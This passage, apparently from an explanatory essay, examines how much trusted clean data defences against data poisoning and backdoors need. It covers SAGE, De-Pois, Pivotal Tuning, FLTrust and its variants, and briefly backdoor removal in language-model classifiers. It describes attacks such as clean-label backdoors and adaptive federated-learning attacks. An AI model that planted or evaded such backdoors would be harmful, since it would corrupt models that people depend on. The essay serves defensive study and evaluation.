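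The formula uses only the average of the reference set, which a few bad images hardly change. To measure their effect, Huang and colleagues poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images with a clean-label backdoor and simulated reference sets of different purity. The table gives the attack's success rate after Mendata, with the number of poisoned images in the reference set in brackets. Without a defence, the rate was 89%.

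| Reference contamination, *q* | About 5,000 reference images | About 10,000 | About 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 7.5% (44) | 23.8% (89) | 31.9% (134) |
| 0.7% | 10.3% (34) | 14.4% (69) | 21.8% (104) |
| 0.5% | 12.0% (24) | 7.7% (49) | 19.8% (74) |
| 0.2% | 5.0% (9) | 3.8% (19) | 5.7% (29) |
| 0 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

At the same *q*, larger reference sets mostly did worse. Mendata never alters the reference images, and the final model trains on them too, so a set of 15,000 with *q* = 0.9% puts 134 of the 500 poisons into training unchanged. The number of poisons in the reference set therefore matters as well as their share.

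Mendata may be less tolerant of a contaminated reference set in general than these results suggest. The reference set in the top row has almost the same contamination as the main dataset, at 1%, so Mendata can hardly have learned from it what clean data looks like. Much of the protection may have come simply from altering the images. The attack relied on faint, precisely calculated changes to the pixels, and adding random noise, without using the reference images, reduced its success to between 32% and 42%. Mendata did only modestly better than random noise with the largest and most contaminated reference set. Huang and colleagues considered only clean-label attacks, so the method might do little against a visible yellow square. When they used a real detector to choose the reference set, Mendata still did well against the backdoor, but it was no better than random noise against attacks on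 a single image.

Mendata also needs far more reference data than the company's 200 photos. The smallest set in the table is about 25 times that size.

### Keeping known poisons as examples

SAGE, as mentioned earlier, also keeps a few confirmed poisons as examples of what to look for. The usual reference set in Han and colleagues' experiments has 22 images: two clean ones from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and two confirmed poisons. That is too few to train a detector on, so SAGE trains a network on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, to place images of the same class close together. It then compares every training image with the 22 and calculates

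score = Σ exp(τ · s_j) · g_j / Σ exp(τ · s_j)

where s_j is the image's similarity to verified image *j*, g_j is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE discards images that score 0.5 or more.

For example, suppose τ is 13, one of two values the paper gives for this setting. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images scores 0.83, so SAGE discards it. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE keeps it.

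On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every test with attacks on a single image, but it also discarded about 270 to 510 clean images. Attack success fell from as high as 100% to 5% or less. SAGE was weaker against clean-label backdoors, where success fell from 91% to 13% for Narcissus and from 90–94% to 27–46% for three variants of another attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 photos in 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, although attack success fell from 30% to 10%.

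SAGE still needs the images marked as clean to be clean. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if they aren't, but the formula gives some idea. If one of the 20 "clean" images in the example is a poison, as similar to the new image as the other two, the score falls from 0.83 to 0.59 and SAGE still discards the new image. If two are, the score falls to 0.46 and SAGE keeps it. If all 500 poisons belong to one class of 5,000 images and the defender relies on annotators like those in the inspection study, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the two "clean" images from that class is a poison, and about a 1% chance that both are.

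An attacker could also make the poisons unlike one another, so that two of them reveal little about the rest. Han and colleagues point out that this would probably make each poison less effective, but they leave testing this to future work. If two attackers poison the same dataset in different ways, examples of one attacker's poisons may not help find the other's.

Finding the first two poisons may be the hardest part. At a contamination rate of 1%, annotators who catch 14% of the poisons would have to look at about 1,400 images to find two, and would also flag about 130 clean ones for an expert to rule out. In the corpus of 10 million documents, an expert who never made a mistake would have to read 80,000 on average to find two. Han and colleagues expect confirmed poisons to come from sources such as forensic work and incident response, which usually begin only after somebody has noticed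 an attack.

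## How much clean data is needed?

A reference set is useful only when the defender has some verified examples to compare the main dataset with, but too few to train on alone. With enough verified examples, the defender could ignore the main dataset, along with anything an attacker has put in it.

One can check that a method works in this range by comparing it with a model trained on the reference set alone. In the experiments described earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues' label correction did far better than training on the trusted photos alone. With one expert recording as a reference, Xu and colleagues' weighting helped a great deal on Hopper but hardly at all on HalfCheetah. Many papers, including the one on De-Pois, leave this comparison out.

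### The sizes that methods assume

The table lists the reference sets that defences from earlier sections usually use. Most of the figures come from Han and colleagues, and the shares are fractions of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

| Method | Use of the reference set | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Compare each training image with it | 22 | 0.04% |
| Frequency detector | Learn what clean images look like | 100 | 0.2% |
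| MW-Net | Learn weights for training examples | 100 | 0.2% |
| BaDLoss | Find the usual pace of learning | 250 | 0.5% |
| MNTD | Train clean and backdoored models | 1,000 | 2% |
| Neural Cleanse | Find a trigger and train it away | 1,000 | 2% |
| I-BAU | Train the model to resist added changes | 1,000 | 2% |
| De-Pois | Train a generator of synthetic examples | 10,000 | 20% |

Researchers chose these sizes for their experiments, and the methods may need more or less data. Alex and colleagues, who developed BaDLoss, used 250 images throughout. They also gave the frequency detector the same 250 images and tested it on a CIFAR-10 dataset with seven simultaneous attacks. It discarded so much data that the final model was right only 10% of the time, no better than guessing. In the purity experiment described earlier, the same type of detector had caught nearly every poison with 100 clean images.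 A size that works against one attack may therefore not work against another.

### How De-Pois does with less

Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois with the amount of poison fixed and the trusted share raised from 5% to 30%. The filter's accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.93 against clean-label poison in CIFAR-10, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 against an attack on a model that predicts house prices.

In a second test, they reduced the share from 5% to 0.5% and report that accuracy and the F1 score fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 on average. The 0.9 figure fits the F1 score better than accuracy, which averaged about 0.83 at 5% in the first test.

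That average combines three datasets of very different sizes. Half a per cent is 250 photos in CIFAR-10, about five houses in the price data, and three points in Fourclass, a small artificial dataset with two numbers per example. A defender with 250 photos therefore can't learn much from the average.

The first test also included Deep k-NN, which needs no reference set. It flags an image if its label disagrees with the labels of the most similar images in the dataset. Its accuracy against the clean-label attack was about 0.91. De-Pois was less accurate than that with 10,000 trusted photos and overtook it only with 15,000, a trusted share of 30%. However, Deep k-NN relies on correct labels, so it is much less suitable when an attacker can change them.

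### Repair and plain fine-tuning

The simplest baseline for methods that repair a trained model is *fine-tuning*, which here means training the suspect model a little further on the reference set. This may be enough by itself. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that fine-tuning on small amounts of trusted data greatly weakened backdoors in a range of models.

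*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) compared fine-tuning with more elaborate repair methods on ten classes from ImageNet. On average across four attacks, fine-tuning reduced attack success from 98% to 1.7% and accuracy by one percentage point. I-BAU reduced attack success slightly further, to 1.3%, but reduced accuracy by seven points. Another specialised method, ANP, barely affected the backdoors.

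In other experiments, the specialised method does much better than fine-tuning. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022) proposes a repair called ARGD, which reduced attack success to 3.6% using clean data equal to 1% of the training set. Fine-tuning and two other repairs did worse even with 20%. The two papers use different attacks and datasets. Fine-tuning also depends on settings such as the size of each training step, so a badly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

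Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, set out to repair models with less trusted data than earlier methods needed. Their method, Pivotal Tuning, makes a copy of the suspect model and trains the copy on the trusted images to minimise

classification error + λ_S · S + λ_P · ‖θ* − θ‖

where θ* and θ are the internal numbers of the copy and the original, and the two λs set the importance of each term. S is large when the copy represents the classes in the same way as the original did. The method therefore looks for a model with nearly the same internal numbers that represents the classes differently. Lukas and Kerschbaum expect the representations of clean images to move during this training while those of images with the trigger stay behind, because no trusted image carries the trigger. The model then no longer confuses the triggered images with the attacker's chosen class.

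They report that this repaired every poisoned model in their survey of attacks, using 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. That is 500 images for CIFAR-10 and about 31,000 for ImageNet, so ImageNet needed far more images in total but fewer per class (31 rather than 50).

The result applies to a moderate amount of poison. Adding more poison makes the backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect, so Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that defenders should combine repair with detection.

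A later attack shows how much the need for clean data can grow. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) planted a backdoor with a different trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using only 2,000 poisoned images. It then tested four repair methods with about 12,800 clean images, or 1% of the dataset, and limited each repair to a 2% loss in accuracy. Attack success fell from 80% to between 70% and 74%. With 8,000 poisoned images, none of the four methods lowered attack success by even half a percentage point.

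Fine-tuning needed about 512,000 clean images, 40% of the dataset, to remove the backdoor completely. A defender with that many clean images should first check how well a model trained on them alone would perform. Schneider and colleagues did not include Pivotal Tuning among the four methods, although two of the researchers had developed it, so it remains unclear whether 31 images per class would have been enough here.

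### Classes

A reference set has to show what is normal in each class, so more classes require more clean data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested a backdoor detector with five to 100 clean images per class. The detector was right more than 80% of the time with ten images per class, and its accuracy levelled off above 25 images per class.

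*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021) explains one way repair fails with too few clean images. Fine-pruning removes network units that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that they serve the backdoor. With one image per class, many healthy units stay inactive too, and attack success after the repair varied widely. More images helped, but the gains became small as the number approached 300 per class.

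A small clean set is also more useful if its examples are spread evenly over the classes. A random draw needs about 50 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one from each of ten equally common classes, and about 9,900 if there are 1,000 classes. A defender who deliberately picks one example from each class needs only 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

Han and colleagues conclude from their tests of SAGE that the spread of clean examples over the classes matters more than the number of verified examples. Two confirmed poisons were enough for SAGE to find most of the rest when the clean examples were spread evenly, but it needed about five when they were drawn at random. The random draw also caused the much larger loss of good images mentioned earlier.

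SAGE's formula suggests a reason. The confirmed poisons all come from the class that the attacker altered, say dogs. A random draw of 20 clean images contains at most one dog about 40% of the time. An ordinary dog photo may then resemble the two poisoned dogs more than it resembles any image in the clean set, in which case SAGE discards it. If this happened to all 4,500 clean dogs in 40% of the trials, the average loss would be 1,800 images, within the reported range of 1,500 to 2,200.

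In the experiment, adding more confirmed poisons did not close the gap. The results don't show whether a larger random sample of clean images would have closed it, so the evidence that the spread of the clean images matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters more than their number.

### Subtle differences and many measurements

The required size also depends on how closely the bad data resembles the good. Suppose the bad photos are slightly brighter on average, and the brightness of good photos has a standard deviation of σ. The average brightness of *m* verified photos is typically off by σ/√*m*, and a difference should be at least twice that to be taken seriously. Detecting a difference ten times smaller therefore takes a hundred times as many examples. If the bad photos are brighter by 0.5σ, 16 verified photos are enough, but if they are brighter by 0.05σ, it takes 1,600.

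This assumes the defender knows to look at brightness. If the defender instead compares 10,000 independent measurements, the largest difference due to chance will be about 4σ/√*m*. With 200 photos that is nearly 0.3σ, which would hide a real difference of 0.05σ in any single measurement. Reducing it to 0.05σ takes about 6,400 photos. The number of dimensions matters much more to a defender who has to estimate every measurement from the verified photos alone, as the earlier threshold of (1 − *ρ*)*d* shows.

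### What the method has to learn from the set

A method that adjusts millions of a model's internal numbers to fit the reference set usually needs more examples than one that only uses the set to compare or choose. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) tests a defence for language models that classify text, in which clean examples guide the choice between candidate models. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences marked as positive or negative, the defence still chose candidates with low attack success when the researchers reduced the clean examples from 50 per class to 20 per class (40 in total). This agrees with the theory described earlier, in which a few verified points are enough to choose from even a long list.

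Repair can also work with very little clean data if the defender has another source of knowledge. *Fine-mixing* (2022) reports that 64 clean examples are enough to remove backdoors from fine-tuned language models in most of the cases tested. Its method mixes the suspect model's weights with those of the general language model it was fine-tuned from, then trains the mixture on the 64 examples. The general model already contains most of the knowledge of language that the repaired model needs, so the examples only have to restore skill at one task. But the defender has to trust the general model as well as the examples.

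SAGE's 22 verified images also depend on the network trained on CIFAR-100, and someone has to vouch for that dataset too. A fair count of the clean data a method needs would include these other sources.

Both language-model results concern classifiers with a few possible answers. A chatbot writes free text and has no fixed list of classes, so "20 per class" has no obvious equivalent for it.

### What the checking costs

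*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023) provides figures for weighing the benefit of clean data against the effort of checking it. The paper tests a repair method called SAU on CIFAR-10, which matches the company's dataset in size and number of classes. The table shows results averaged over three attacks. The last column is based on the assumption that an employee takes two minutes to check an image.

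| Checked images | Accuracy | Attack success | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | 92.7% | 98.1% | None |
| 10 | 50.0% | 9.0% | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 69.5% | 4.4% | 1.7 hours |
| 500 | 86.5% | 3.5% | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 3.5% | 33 hours |
| 2,500 | 89.5% | 2.7% | 83 hours |

Repairing a model with ten clean images lowers the attack's success rate nearly enough, but the repaired model gets half of all ordinary photos wrong. A low attack success rate doesn't show that a model still works, since one that guessed at random among ten classes would give the attacker's answer only 10% of the time. As Lukas and Kerschbaum point out, anyone can remove a backdoor by resetting the model, which also removes everything else it has learned. Most of the work of checking images therefore goes towards keeping the model accurate.

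Going from 50 images to 500 takes 15 more hours of work and adds 17 percentage points of accuracy. The next 500 images take about 17 hours and add two points. The last 1,500 take 50 hours and add 0.8 of a point. That last gain may be chance, since accuracy for one of the three attacks was higher with 500 images than with 2,500. If the gain is real, its value depends on how much the company uses the program. With a million photos a year, it would mean 8,000 fewer mistakes, which could easily justify 50 hours of work.

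Checking the company's 200 photos would take just under seven hours. That number of photos falls between two rows of the table, so the company's repaired model might be right about 80% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model on 2,500 trusted photos alone, and it was right only about 60% of the time. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed, but the poisoned main dataset still seems well worth using here.

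Checking a clean set by hand takes much longer for larger datasets. The 12,800 ImageNet images that barely weakened the universal backdoor would take over 400 hours to check at two minutes each, and the 512,000 that removed it would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Two minutes may also be far too little to spot clean-label poison, which the professional annotators in the earlier study mostly missed.

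### Why there is no general rule

No general rule determines how large *m* should be. A percentage of the main dataset is a poor guide, because 0.5% can mean 250 photos or three points. The number of clean examples per class is more informative, but it ranges from two for SAGE to about 500 for fine-tuning against the universal backdoor.

Even a rule for how much clean data a single method needs would require better evidence than most papers provide. Researchers would need to report accuracy and attack success at several reference set sizes, down to the point where the method fails, and give those sizes as counts as well as percentages. They would need to repeat each test with different draws of the reference set, since one draw of 20 images can cover every class while another misses two. They would also need to vary the number of classes, the contamination rate and the subtlety of the attack,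 and list any other data or models that the method assumes are trustworthy.

The results at each size should appear next to those of simple alternatives: training on the reference set alone, fine-tuning on it, and a method that needs no reference set. *BaDExpert* (2023) does part of this. It compares three detectors of trigger-carrying inputs, giving each the same 200, 400 or 2,000 clean examples, and one of the three can also work with none.

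## How far may the reference set differ from the main data?

A reference set can be pure and large and still differ from the main data. If the company's employee checks 2,000 photos instead of 200 but takes them all from one wildlife magazine, the extra photos won't show what animals look like in holiday snapshots.

The simplest difference is in class proportions. Suppose the reference set has 20 photos of each animal, but 40% of the good photos in the main dataset show dogs. If the company knows this, it can count each reference dog four times and every other animal two-thirds of a time. It can't correct this way for a class or group that the reference set lacks, such as animals photographed at night.

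Recording conditions can differ too. The reference set may contain every animal in the right proportion, but in sharp photos from a good camera, while the scraped photos are small and blurry. Nearly every unpoisoned photo in the main dataset then differs a little from all the reference photos.

A reference set that once matched the main data can also stop matching it over time. Suppose engineers at a plant verify 100 readings when they install a sensor, which then drifts by 0.05 standard deviations a year. The average of 100 readings is off by about 0.1 standard deviations by chance, so the drift is as large as the chance error after two years and five times as large after ten. Verifying 10,000 readings at installation would not correct for the drift, because all of them would be equally out of date.

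### When unfamiliar data looks like poison

Many defences treat distance from the reference set as evidence of poison, so they also reject good night photos if the reference set has none. Suppose 5% of the company's 49,000 good photos show animals at night. A filter that removes photos unlike the reference set might catch 900 of the 1,000 bad photos along with all 2,450 good night photos. Nearly three-quarters of the photos it removed would then be good.

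The company might not notice, because it would probably test the finished model on photos like the ones it has checked, and none of those shows an animal at night. It could loosen the filter to keep the night photos, but this would also let in any poison that looks about as unfamiliar.

If the reference set leaves out a group, the defence can mistake that group's honest data for poisoned data. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word from what people type. People in Wisconsin may write much like one another but differently from people in Alabama. If the reference set comes only from people in Wisconsin, an honest user in Alabama can look like an attacker.

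### A reference set for federated learning

Keyboards of this kind can use *federated learning*, in which many clients, such as phones, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back an *update*, a list of changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages the updates and applies the result to the model. Because the server has no access to the data, it can't filter out bad examples. A single malicious client can also send an update large enough to outweigh all the others.

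Older defences compare the clients' updates with one another and remove outliers, or take the median of each number. They can fail when there are many malicious clients or when these clients choose their updates carefully. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, instead give the server a small reference set of its own, usually 100 examples. They mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create such a set. Each round works as follows:

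1. The server trains the current model on the reference set, just as the clients train it on their data, and obtains its own update, g₀.
2. It compares the direction of each client's update, g_i, with that of g₀ by calculating the cosine similarity, (g_i · g₀) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g₀‖). This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The client's trust score equals the similarity, or zero if the similarity is negative.
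3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and applies the result to the model.

Suppose the model has only two internal numbers, the server's update is (5, 0), and there are three clients.

| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
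| B | (30, −40) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (3, −4) |
| C | (−3, 4) | −0.6 | 0 | (−3, 4) |

The combined update is [0.8 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (3, −4)] / 1.4, or about (3.6, 0). A plain average would be about (10.3, −11), nearly all of it from client B, which inflated its update tenfold. Under FLTrust, the inflation doesn't increase B's influence, but B still has 43% of the total weight because its update points partly in the same direction as the server's.

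Client C has no influence. It may be an attacker trying to undo the training or the phone of an honest user who photographs animals only at night, and the rule can't distinguish between the two.

Cao and colleagues also tested versions of the rule with one part changed, using the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. When they allowed negative trust scores, the model got 28% of the digits wrong even without an attack, compared with 5% for the full rule. Under every attack tested, it got at least 90% wrong. Training on the reference set alone gave an error of 21%, so using the clients' data made the model much more accurate.

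In another version, the server added its own update to the average with a trust score of 1. Under the strongest attack, this raised the error from 6% to 94%. Cao and colleagues attribute this version's weaker results to the small size of the reference set, but size hardly explains an error above 90%, the rate expected from random guessing.

### The theorem and the 100 examples

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned model can end up from the best possible one, whatever the number of malicious clients. After t rounds, the distance is at most

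(1 − r)^t · (starting distance) + 12αΔ/r, with Δ = σ₁ · √(2/*m*) · √(*d* ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

Here *m* is the size of the reference set, *d* is the number of model parameters, and α is the size of a training step. σ₁ measures how much the gradient varies between samples, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and r is the rate at which training is supposed to close the gap. If r is between zero and one, the first term vanishes over time, leaving an error floor roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*).

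The proof assumes that the error has a single minimum. It also assumes that the reference set and every client's data are independent samples from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover the client with the night photos.

The floor is high even when the reference set matches the main data. The network for handwritten digits has over 100,000 parameters (*d*), so with 100 reference examples (*m*), √(*d*/*m*) is above 30. Reducing it to one would take over 100,000 reference examples, more than the 60,000 in MNIST's training set.

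In the experiments on handwritten digits, though, 100 reference examples were enough. Cao and colleagues tried reference sets of 50 to 500 examples. With 100, the error under attack was close to that of plain averaging without an attack, and larger sets reduced it only slightly.

The theorem requires the server's update to be accurate in all *d* dimensions, but the trust scores work if its direction is roughly right. An honest client gets some weight as long as its update is less than 90 degrees from the server's. This resembles the earlier result that choosing between candidate answers takes far fewer verified examples than estimating an answer from scratch.

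The theorem also appears to have a more basic problem. One step of the proof shows that the combined gradient differs from the true one by at most twice the true one's length, plus a term for the reference set's error. A gradient pointing in the opposite direction could satisfy this limit, so the step doesn't show that training makes any progress.

The same problem appears in the formula for 1 − r, which is √(1 − μ²/4L²) + 2αL plus a term for the reference set's error. Here μ and L are lower and upper bounds on how sharply the error surface curves. The square root comes from a standard calculation with a step size of α = μ/2L². At that step size, the first two terms always add up to more than one (about 1.1 if μ is a tenth of L), so the limit grows with every round instead of levelling off, and the case for FLTrust depends on its experiments.

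### Skewed reference sets

Cao and colleagues used six datasets, mostly with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. With a representative reference set of 100 examples, the error under attacks aimed at overall accuracy was at most four percentage points higher than the error of plain averaging without an attack.

The researchers created a mismatch by drawing a growing share of the reference set from one class and the rest evenly from the others. The table gives the error rate for two ten-class datasets, where random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

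| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (even) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

FLTrust tolerates a moderately skewed reference set but fails abruptly as the skew grows. In tests on CIFAR-10 without an attack, it ruined the model when 80% of the reference set came from one class, which made it worse than plain averaging, with its error of 16%.

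We can't separate the effect of skew from the effect of size using this table. When 80 of 100 examples come from one class, the other nine classes have about two each. A set of 1,000 with the same skew would have about 22 each and might do much better.

The attacker in the "adaptive attack" columns knows the rule and every client's update. It searches for malicious updates that push the combined update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise take. It starts from an older attack, tries small random changes, and moves each malicious update in whichever direction increases the damage. With a representative reference set, FLTrust withstood this attack when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

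Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They designed their adaptive attack to raise the overall error, and they didn't design an adaptive backdoor attack. The backdoor attack they tested multiplies its updates by the number of clients, but the rescaling step undoes this, and the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time. A backdoor attack designed to keep its update close to the server's direction might succeed more often.

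*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) introduces a newer attack in which the malicious clients never communicate. Each client calculates an honest update and then adds a step in the opposite direction. It sets the length of this step according to how much the shared model has changed in recent rounds, so that its update doesn't stand out. FLTrust was the most consistent of the defences tested in the paper.

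The paper also varied the skew of its reference set on Purchase, a collection of shopping records in 100 classes. Skew is again the share of the reference set that comes from one class. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the loss.

| Skew parameter | Accuracy, no attack | Percentage points lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.91% | 8.83 | 65.08% |
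| 0.3 | 71.52% | 9.95 | 61.57% |
| 0.5 | 68.50% | 10.25 | 58.25% |
| 0.7 | 61.90% | 14.82 | 47.08% |
| 0.9 | 60.22% | 17.11 | 43.11% |

Accuracy declines steadily here, whereas on CIFAR-10 it collapsed suddenly. With a reference set of 100 and a skew of 0.9, only about ten examples remain for the other 99 classes, so at least 89 classes must be missing. Yet the model was still right 60% of the time without an attack. One reason may be that the clients in Mouri and colleagues' standard set-up all have similar data, so updates from honest clients are similar too. In the CIFAR-10 test, about half of each client's images came from a single class.

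The table probably understates the harm from a skewed reference set, because it has no row for an even one. A skew of 0.1 is even for ten classes, but for 100 classes it gives one class ten times its fair share.

### Correcting an update instead of dropping it

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, object that FLTrust gives honest clients with unusual data a score of zero. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for participants who may behave in any way at all.) Their method, BR-DRAG, keeps every client but turns its update towards the server's. It rescales the updates as FLTrust does, replaces each one with

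(1 − λ_i) · g_i + λ_i · g₀, where λ_i = c · (1 − cosine similarity)

and takes a plain average. The constant c was 0.5 in the experiments, so an update that already points in the server's direction stays as it is, while one that points the opposite way becomes a copy of the server's.

With the three clients from the earlier example, the corrected updates are (4.1, 2.7), (3.4, −3.2) and (3.4, 0.8), which average to about (3.6, 0.1). Client C now has some influence, but its λ is 0.8, so BR-DRAG keeps only a fifth of its own update. Across the three clients, the server's update makes up 37% of the mixture. BR-DRAG therefore gives unusual clients more influence but relies more directly on the reference set, which is a problem when the reference set is wrong.

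Xiao and colleagues' default reference set has 3,000 clean examples, 30 times FLTrust's usual 100, although they describe this size as consistent with FLTrust.

One test of BR-DRAG measured the effect of mismatch by removing three classes from the reference set but not from the clients' data. BR-DRAG became less accurate but still did better than FLTrust with a reference set that had all the classes. In a second test, with 5% of the reference set corrupted, BR-DRAG was about as accurate as FLTrust with a clean set.

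Xiao and colleagues show these results only as curves, and they identify the dataset as CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the caption. The discrepancy matters because removing three classes is a much larger change when there are ten than when there are 100. The corruption was also fairly harmless, because it came from an attack that adds random noise instead of a shared trigger.

### A separate reference set for each group

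Rassou and Gonzalez propose giving each group of similar clients its own reference set. In the keyboard example, there could be one for each state. An intermediate server runs FLTrust within each group, and a central server then averages the groups' updates. An honest user in Alabama is compared only with the Alabama reference set.

They tested this method, FoggyTrust, with ten groups of ten clients. The clients in each group shared the same most common class, and the group's reference set had the same skew. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the basic version. Krum and Trim are attacks designed to beat two older defences.

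| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Trim | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Scaling (backdoor) | 50.4% | 52.1% |

The large gains against Krum and Trim fit the idea that a local reference set works better. But each group had 100 reference examples, so FoggyTrust used 1,000 in total, ten times as many as FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead divided 100 examples among the ten groups, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. FLTrust reached 95% with the same 100 examples in one set. Rassou and Gonzalez didn't test FLTrust with 1,000 examples, so we can't tell whether the gains came from the groups or the extra clean data.

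The comparison also depends on how well Rassou and Gonzalez reproduced FLTrust. They measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 53% without an attack and 32% under the Krum attack, while Cao and colleagues had reported 82% in both cases. Rassou and Gonzalez call the original results abnormally high.

Small groups are also easier for attackers to take over. If 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, are split at random into groups of ten, there is more than a one-in-five chance that at least half the clients in some group are malicious. Attackers who can choose their group can reach that share without relying on chance. Rassou and Gonzalez suggest that FoggyTrust does worse against label flipping because its groups are small, since updates from wrongly labelled data look plausible and there are fewer honest clients to outweigh them.

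The second experiment is closer to the company's problem. It uses wildlife photos from automatic cameras at three sites, in semi-desert, savanna and grassland, with ten clients per site. Plain averaging did best in all three tests (no attack, label flipping and the Trim attack). The Trim attack reduced FLTrust's accuracy from 64% to 43%, but FoggyTrust's only from 65% to 60%.

Rassou and Gonzalez explain that photos from one site still vary with weather, light and camera position, so even a local reference set isn't very representative. They also trained for only 200 rounds, compared with 1,500 on CIFAR-10, so the methods might rank differently in a longer test. In the 200-round test, both defences did more harm than the attacks did to an undefended system.

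### Should the server hold any data?

Mouri and colleagues object that keeping a reference set on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning, that the server stores no client data. People take part in such systems because their messages or medical records stay where they are, so a defence that required some of them to hand over this data would remove their reason for taking part.

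Xiao and colleagues reply that the reference set doesn't have to come from the clients. An institution can use data it already owns, or collect a small number of examples from people who consent. Mouri and colleagues themselves recommend FLTrust wherever a small trusted set is available.

The reply answers the privacy objection but makes the mismatch worse. Organisations often turn to federated learning because they can't collect the real data, so they have to judge that data against a reference set from somewhere else. Google's employees can type 100 sentences without compromising anyone's privacy, but they probably don't write like typical users. A hospital may find it hardest to get consent from patients with rare or stigmatised diseases. The reference set would then lack data on those diseases, and such data would look suspicious when it came from another hospital.

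### How much bias is too much?

The tolerable difference depends on the method and the data, but in the simplest case it can be calculated. Suppose a defender wants to estimate an average from *m* verified examples with standard deviation σ. The average of those examples is off by about σ/√*m*. The main dataset is so large that chance hardly affects its average, but that average is off by a fixed bias, *b*. Pooling the two datasets improves the estimate only if *b* is below about σ/√*m*. With σ = 1 and *m* = 100, the threshold is 0.1.

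A defender who knew the size of the bias could choose the best mixture by giving the main dataset's average a weight of (σ²/*m*) / (σ²/*m* + b²). For σ = 1 and *m* = 100, where the verified examples alone have an error of 0.1, this gives:

| Bias, b | Weight on the main dataset | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.071 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.095 |

Below the threshold, the main dataset helps a lot. At three times the threshold, even the best mixture reduces the error by only 5%. The threshold falls as the reference set grows. With 10,000 verified examples it is 0.01, so the main dataset has to be far better to help much.

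In practice the defender doesn't know the bias b. They can estimate it as the difference between the two averages, but the verified average is off by about 0.1, so the reference set is too small to measure b in the range where the size of b matters.

Shuxiao Chen and others (2021) analysed this problem for medical researchers who want to add ordinary patient records to a randomised trial. They found that such researchers can get close to the best achievable accuracy without knowing the bias, but generally cannot give a margin of error that reflects the improvement. A defender may therefore benefit from the main dataset without being able to show that it helped.

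García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Shrinkage through multiple identifiability*, also advise pooling when the bias is low. They study how to combine several estimates of one quantity, each of which may be biased. As more estimates are combined, the result approaches the right answer if the biases are independent and average out to zero, but not if they lean in one direction. An attacker's changes won't cancel out, though natural differences between websites or hospitals may partly do so.

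All of this assumes the verified sample is unbiased. If the company's 200 photos all show daylight but its customers also take pictures at night, the reference set is biased and the main dataset represents customers' photos better. The difference between the two averages doesn't show which set is biased.

### Weighting whole sources

If the main dataset comes from several sources, the defender can compare each one with the reference set. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) measure the *discrepancy* of a source, D_i, as the largest gap that any classifier under consideration shows between its error rate on that source and its error rate on the reference set. They then choose weights α_i that add up to one and minimise

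Σ α_i · D_i + λ · √(Σ α_i² / n_i)

where n_i is the number of examples from source *i*, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over as many examples as possible.

For example, let λ be 1 and suppose two websites supply 1,000 photos each. If their discrepancies are 0.02 and 0.04, the best weights are 75% and 25%. If they are 0.02 and 0.20, the second website gets no weight. Its discrepancy could be that high because many of its labels are false or because it is the only one with night photos.

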